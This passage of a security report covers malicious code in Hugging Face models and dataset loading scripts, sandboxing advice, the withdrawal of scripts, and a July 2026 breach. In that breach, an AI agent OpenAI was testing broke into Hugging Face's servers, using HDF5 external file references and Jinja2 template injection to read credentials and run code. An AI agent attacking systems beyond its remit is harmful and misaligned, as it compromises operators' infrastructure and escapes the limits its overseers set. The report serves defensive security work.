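Stricter scanning would produce many false alarms. Legitimate model code also downloads files, reads settings from the environment and starts other programs. Bandit flagged 2,824 repositories on Hugging Face, about 90 times as many as Pluto Security found in the fake Qwen2 campaign. If Hugging Face blocked everything that looked suspicious, it would block many legitimate models, and if it only showed warnings, users would learn to ignore them.

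People can also download a hostile model before the scan results arrive, because scanning happens after the upload. In the March case, some scanners still had the file in their queue three days after it went online.

### Isolating the model

A sandbox limits the damage when hostile code runs. None of the five sites had a comprehensive sandbox for custom code, and Siddiq and colleagues recommend making sandboxing the default. A website can't do this alone because the code runs on the user's computer. The loading library or the user has to provide the isolation.

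The most useful step is to keep passwords and keys off the machine. The program in JFrog's case looked for environment variables and access tokens, and would have found little to steal on a machine without valuable ones. But mining doesn't require credentials, so the user should also restrict the machine's internet access, without which a miner can't earn money and a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker.

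Allowing connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped the credential stealer, which sent its stolen data there. Removing the user's key would not have stopped it either, because it carried its own key for uploading. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the Hub but blocking uploads to it. A stricter approach is to download all the files first and then load the model with the network off.

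This takes work because the user must set up a separate environment, give it access to the graphics processor, and install in advance any packages the model needs. For code from a stranger, a separate virtual or physical machine is safer than a container, because a container shares the core of the host's operating system and one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could escape from one.

A sandbox also can't protect the data a user gives the model. Hostile code can stay active while the model runs, read every prompt and change the answers. If the model handles confidential documents or sends its answers to other systems, someone still has to read the code or trust its author.

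### Moving the code into the library

Many developers in the discussions asked for a more lasting solution: adding the model's architecture to transformers so that users could leave remote code off. Built-in support also makes some attacks easier to spot. Transformers already supports Qwen2, Llama and Mistral, the model families that the attackers imitated in autumn 2026, so an ordinary model from one of these families should not need `trust_remote_code=True`, and instructions to set it are a reason for suspicion. Leaving the flag off would have blocked the Python code in both campaigns, but this protection depends on users removing the flag from old scripts.

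Most of the work of adding an architecture to the library falls to maintainers, who must review it, test it and keep it working as the library changes. Siddiq and colleagues cite a count of more than 4,000 distinct architectures on the Hub, and many of them will never have enough users to justify that work. Reviewers can also miss problems, as they did with LightGlue. Adding popular architectures would protect more people than adding obscure ones. Researchers who work with new or unusual models will still need custom code, and isolating that code protects them better.

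## Dataset loading scripts and why they were removed

Hugging Face still allows custom code for models but no longer for datasets. Until July 2025, a dataset repository could contain a loading script, a Python file that the company's `datasets` library downloaded and ran on the user's computer. For most of its history, the library ran these scripts without asking permission.

### What a loading script did

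Users load a dataset by calling `load_dataset` with the name of its repository. If the repository contained a Python file with the same name as the dataset, the library downloaded, cached and imported the file, as an early Hugging Face guide described. The file defined a class called a builder, which the library used to fetch the raw data and turn it into rows and columns. The library then saved the result in a format that programs can read quickly.

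According to *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people wrote scripts when the library couldn't read the data's format or when the data needed complex preparation, such as matching recordings in one archive with transcripts in another. A script could also download data from another website, such as a university's server, which helped dataset authors who did not want to upload a copy to the Hub or had no right to.

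Transformers required permission to run custom code from the start, but the `datasets` library at first did not, so an ordinary call to `load_dataset` could run a stranger's program. Hugging Face asked users on the library's introductory page to check scripts before running them and to pin the repository revision. Someone who had not read that page could easily assume that loading a dataset only downloaded data.

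### Nine malicious scripts

Zhao and colleagues built a tool called MalHug to look for malicious code on the Hub. It ran for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 it had covered 176,386 datasets, of which 6,578 (3.73%) had loading scripts.

MalHug examined the scripts with static analysis, in three steps.

1. It searched each script for risky functions, such as those that run text as code, start other programs or open network connections.
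2. It traced how data moved through the suspicious scripts. Reading the computer's settings is normal, and so is contacting a server, but a script that sends those settings to a server may be stealing them.
3. It compared the code with known patterns, such as hidden shell commands, which the second step could miss.

Researchers then reviewed the results by hand and found nine malicious scripts, about one in 730. The team's list of risky functions includes only 25 calls that started other programs, so most script authors evidently did not need to do this to prepare their data.

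Zhao and colleagues describe two of the nine scripts in detail. One, in a repository called `Besthpz/best`, closed Chrome, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. The other, in `Yash2998db/stan_small`, collected operating system details and a list of running programs, and sent them off with the user's account name. This code was in the builder's initialisation method, so it ran as soon as the library created the builder, before any data had loaded.

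The second script may have been an experiment, since it took nothing of obvious value. Some of the models and scripts the researchers classified as malicious were harmless demonstrations by other researchers. They don't report how many people ran any of the nine scripts. Only a small share of scripts was malicious, but users had little protection from those that were, because the library ran dataset scripts by default and none of the five other scanning tools in the team's comparison examined them.

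### How Hugging Face withdrew scripts

Hugging Face took about a year and a half to remove loading scripts.

| Version of `datasets` | Released | What happened if a dataset had a script |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.16.0 | Until December 2023 | The script ran without a question |
| 2.16.0 | December 2023 | The library used a Parquet copy if it could, and otherwise ran the script with a warning |
| 2.20.0 | June 2024 | A script ran only with the user's permission |
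| 4.0.0 | July 2025 | The load stopped with an error |

Version 2.16.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library introduced the `trust_remote_code` argument, according to its release notes. At first, scripts still ran by default, so setting the argument to `True` only hid a warning. Users could refuse all scripts by setting the environment variable `HF_DATASETS_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE=0`.

Version 2.16.0 also made many scripts unnecessary. Hugging Face had already converted many datasets to Parquet, a standard file format for tables, and stored the copies in a separate branch of each repository. The new version loaded these copies where possible, and Hugging Face said this was enough to load most of the older datasets that had scripts.

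Hugging Face had planned to require permission starting with the next major release, 3.0.0, but made the change earlier, in 2.20.0. The release notes for 2.20.0 include the line "Remove default `trust_remote_code=True`".

Some of Hugging Face's own code and documentation set `trust_remote_code=True` for the user. When Hugging Face added the argument, it also added this setting to documentation examples for two large text collections, OSCAR and mC4. Optimum, its library for making models run faster, had set the value to `True` by default for some datasets. *Modify token classification processor default dataset args* (echarlaix, 2024) removed that default and suggested changing the dataset instead.

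During 2024 the maintainers also removed instructions for scripts from the documentation. *Remove more script docs*, by the maintainer lhoestq (2024), deleted more of them that August. When severo (2024) revised the library's error messages a week later, lhoestq welcomed the chance to remove mentions of scripts. Version 4.0.0 removed both script loading and the `trust_remote_code` argument. Users of that version cannot choose to trust a script, because `load_dataset` can no longer run one.

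### Abuse was one reason among several

Scripts were a risk to Hugging Face as well as its users. The Hub shows dataset previews, and to generate one for a dataset with a script, the company had to run the author's code on its own servers. Hugging Face said in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* that it had disabled these previews "because some people were abusing it". It advised authors to remove their scripts and upload the data in a standard format such as CSV or Parquet.

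Security was clearly part of the decision to withdraw scripts. Hugging Face listed the new `trust_remote_code` argument in version 2.16.0 under "Security features". But it gave no reason for the final removal in the 4.0.0 release notes, and the maintainers often had practical reasons for replacing individual scripts.

In *Remove dataset script*, a discussion on one dataset's page, lhoestq deleted a loading script to make the preview work. The dataset's author wanted to keep the script and asked why Wikipedia's dataset could have both a script and a preview. The maintainer replied that the author's script, unlike Wikipedia's, read files through a tool that did not receive the user's login details, and added that the library should probably support this. In *Replace script with data files*, mariosasko replaced another script because a planned change to the library required it.

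Scripts also made the library harder to develop. Its developers can optimise how it reads a Parquet file, but they can't predict what a script will do. By 2024, some improvements applied only to datasets without scripts, including a new cache layout and a command for deleting part of a dataset. After removing scripts, the developers no longer had to maintain two ways of loading data. They did not give this as their reason, but it would explain why they removed scripts completely when users already had to opt in to running them.

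### Datasets that stopped loading

Version 4.0.0 broke every dataset that still had a loading script. One was GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that the dataset no longer loaded and asked for a version without the script. One of GAIA's maintainers replied that she had no time to make the change and invited others to do it.

Another user then offered a Parquet version, but GAIA did not fit the format neatly because some of its questions come with attachments, which can be PDFs, images or spreadsheets. The library can automatically open a column of images or a column of PDFs, but not a column that mixes them. The user suggested a column with the location of each attachment. This keeps all the data, but people who use GAIA have to open the files themselves, which a script could have done for them.

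CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for training programs to recognise names in text, also stopped loading. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user reported that the basic command they had learned now produced an error. They could either load a converted copy, `lhoestq/conll2003`, or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Someone got the same advice in *raw_datasets = load_dataset("conll2003")* and asked why the error remained after they added "lhoestq/" to the code. The prefix is meant to select a different repository, under the maintainer's account, that contains the data without a script.

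Some of these failures may have been avoidable. The library code shown in the CoNLL-2003 thread's error message looks for a script and stops if it finds one, before it reaches the step that uses the Parquet copy. A dataset that version 3.6.0 could load safely from Parquet can therefore fail in 4.0.0 just because its old script is still in the repository.

### Converting the data or keeping the old library

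Converting a dataset to Parquet is the better long-term solution. Someone has to run the script once, preferably in a sandbox, and upload the result, but after that nobody else has to run the author's code. Hugging Face provides a command for the conversion, so the owner of a simple dataset may need only a few minutes.

Replacing a loading script with data files has drawbacks. A script can build many versions of a dataset from the same source, such as one for each language, but the owner must now store each version separately. The owner also needs permission to publish the data, which may not have been necessary when the script downloaded it from its original site. If the owner doesn't convert the dataset, someone else must publish a converted copy, and users have to find it and decide whether it is accurate. A bad copy could contain altered data, although it could not run code through a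 loading script.

Keeping an old version of the library is quicker, and it works for datasets that nobody has converted, but it also keeps the ability to run scripts. Version 3.6.0 runs them only with the user's permission. Versions before 2.20.0 run them by default, so a user who follows the advice to install "3.6.0 or earlier" could have less protection than they expect. An old library also misses later security fixes and, according to the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, may need an older version of a second Hugging Face package.

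That thread also describes a third option, in which a user puts a builder class in their own program, calls it directly and saves the result. Version 4.0.0 stopped `load_dataset` from running scripts, but the builder classes still work. This option suits people who wrote the script themselves. Someone using a stranger's script would have to download it and run it deliberately, which is no safer but is harder to do by accident.

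### Why datasets could give up code and models could not

The usual explanation for the difference is that most data fits standard formats, while a new model architecture does not. The evidence supports the claim about data, since more than 96% of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues examined had no script, and Hugging Face could convert most of the older datasets that had one.

But rarity can't explain why Hugging Face removed custom code for datasets and kept it for models, because it is at least as unusual among models. Siddiq and colleagues found signs of custom code in 1.74% of model repositories, less than half the share of datasets with scripts in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different criteria and their figures are more than a year apart.

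A better explanation is that a loading script only has to run once. Its output is a table, which anyone can save and share without the script. A model's code has to run again for every new input, and nobody can compute all of a language model's answers in advance, so its users still need the code.

The ONNX file format stores a model's calculation as data, in the form of a sequence of operations from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues rate it as secure because a file can't add arbitrary code. The format works well for finished models that use standard operations, but researchers often want to change an architecture or train it further, which is much easier with Python code. As with built-in architectures, someone must first add support for each new operation.

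Datasets have a similar problem, because when authors can't supply code for an unusual format, the library's developers have to write a reader for it. They have done this for several formats. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that support for HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, was added after loading scripts were removed. Like a built-in architecture, a built-in reader needs only one review, but it still has to process files from strangers.

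### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection in a dataset's configuration, both of which ran code in the company's dataset-processing system. The quoted phrase seems to describe a loading script, though the company had removed loading scripts from its public library a year earlier.

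According to the part of Hugging Face's later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), both attacks instead targeted one loader that followed settings supplied with a dataset. The first attack made the loader reveal local files, and only the second ran code. The later account is more reliable because it is more specific and matches the explanation given by the organisation that maintains HDF5.

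An HDF5 file can refer to other files on the same computer for its data, a feature called external raw storage. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) explains that the attacker uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to files on Hugging Face's server. The loader opened the server's files as if they were part of the dataset, and the service returned their contents, including passwords and access tokens, without running any code from the attacker.

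The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* calls this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its access on their behalf. The group blames Hugging Face's service, arguing that external storage has been a documented feature since 1998 and worked as intended. The group has an interest in defending its format, but its argument is sound because the service let strangers choose which files it read. The group also accepts that a feature designed for trusted scientists needs stricter defaults now that public websites open files from anyone.

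The second attack used a template, a piece of text with gaps for a program to fill in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the template was in a specification of where the loader should find parts of the data. The template software, Jinja2, can evaluate expressions as well as insert text. Without restrictions, an expression can reach Python's own functions, so a setting that looks like data can run code.

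Both attacks took place in Hugging Face's internal services. Elastic, a security company that analysed the published accounts, says they occurred in a worker that converted datasets and that Hugging Face has closed both attack paths. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found that the attacker had not altered them. None of these accounts describes an attack on people who used the public `datasets` library.

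The public library may still have had similar weaknesses. It has its own HDF5 reader, and any program that opens a stranger's HDF5 file could read other local files unless it rejects external references. This is usually less serious on a personal computer than on a public server, because the contents stay on the machine unless the user shares them.

A separate flaw in the public library shows how that can happen. OSV's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected datasets made of folders of files, such as images, and a list of the file names. The library did not check that each listed file was inside the dataset's folder, so an attacker could list a private file elsewhere on the user's computer. If the user then saved the dataset or uploaded it to the Hub, the library included the private file's contents.

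Removing loading scripts did not prevent this, because the attack needed only a file name. Programs that read untrusted data still have to check every location the data refers to, and they should run without access to files or passwords they don't need. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in July 2026, after the release of version 5.0.0. Anyone who stays on version 3.6.0 to keep an old script working is still vulnerable.
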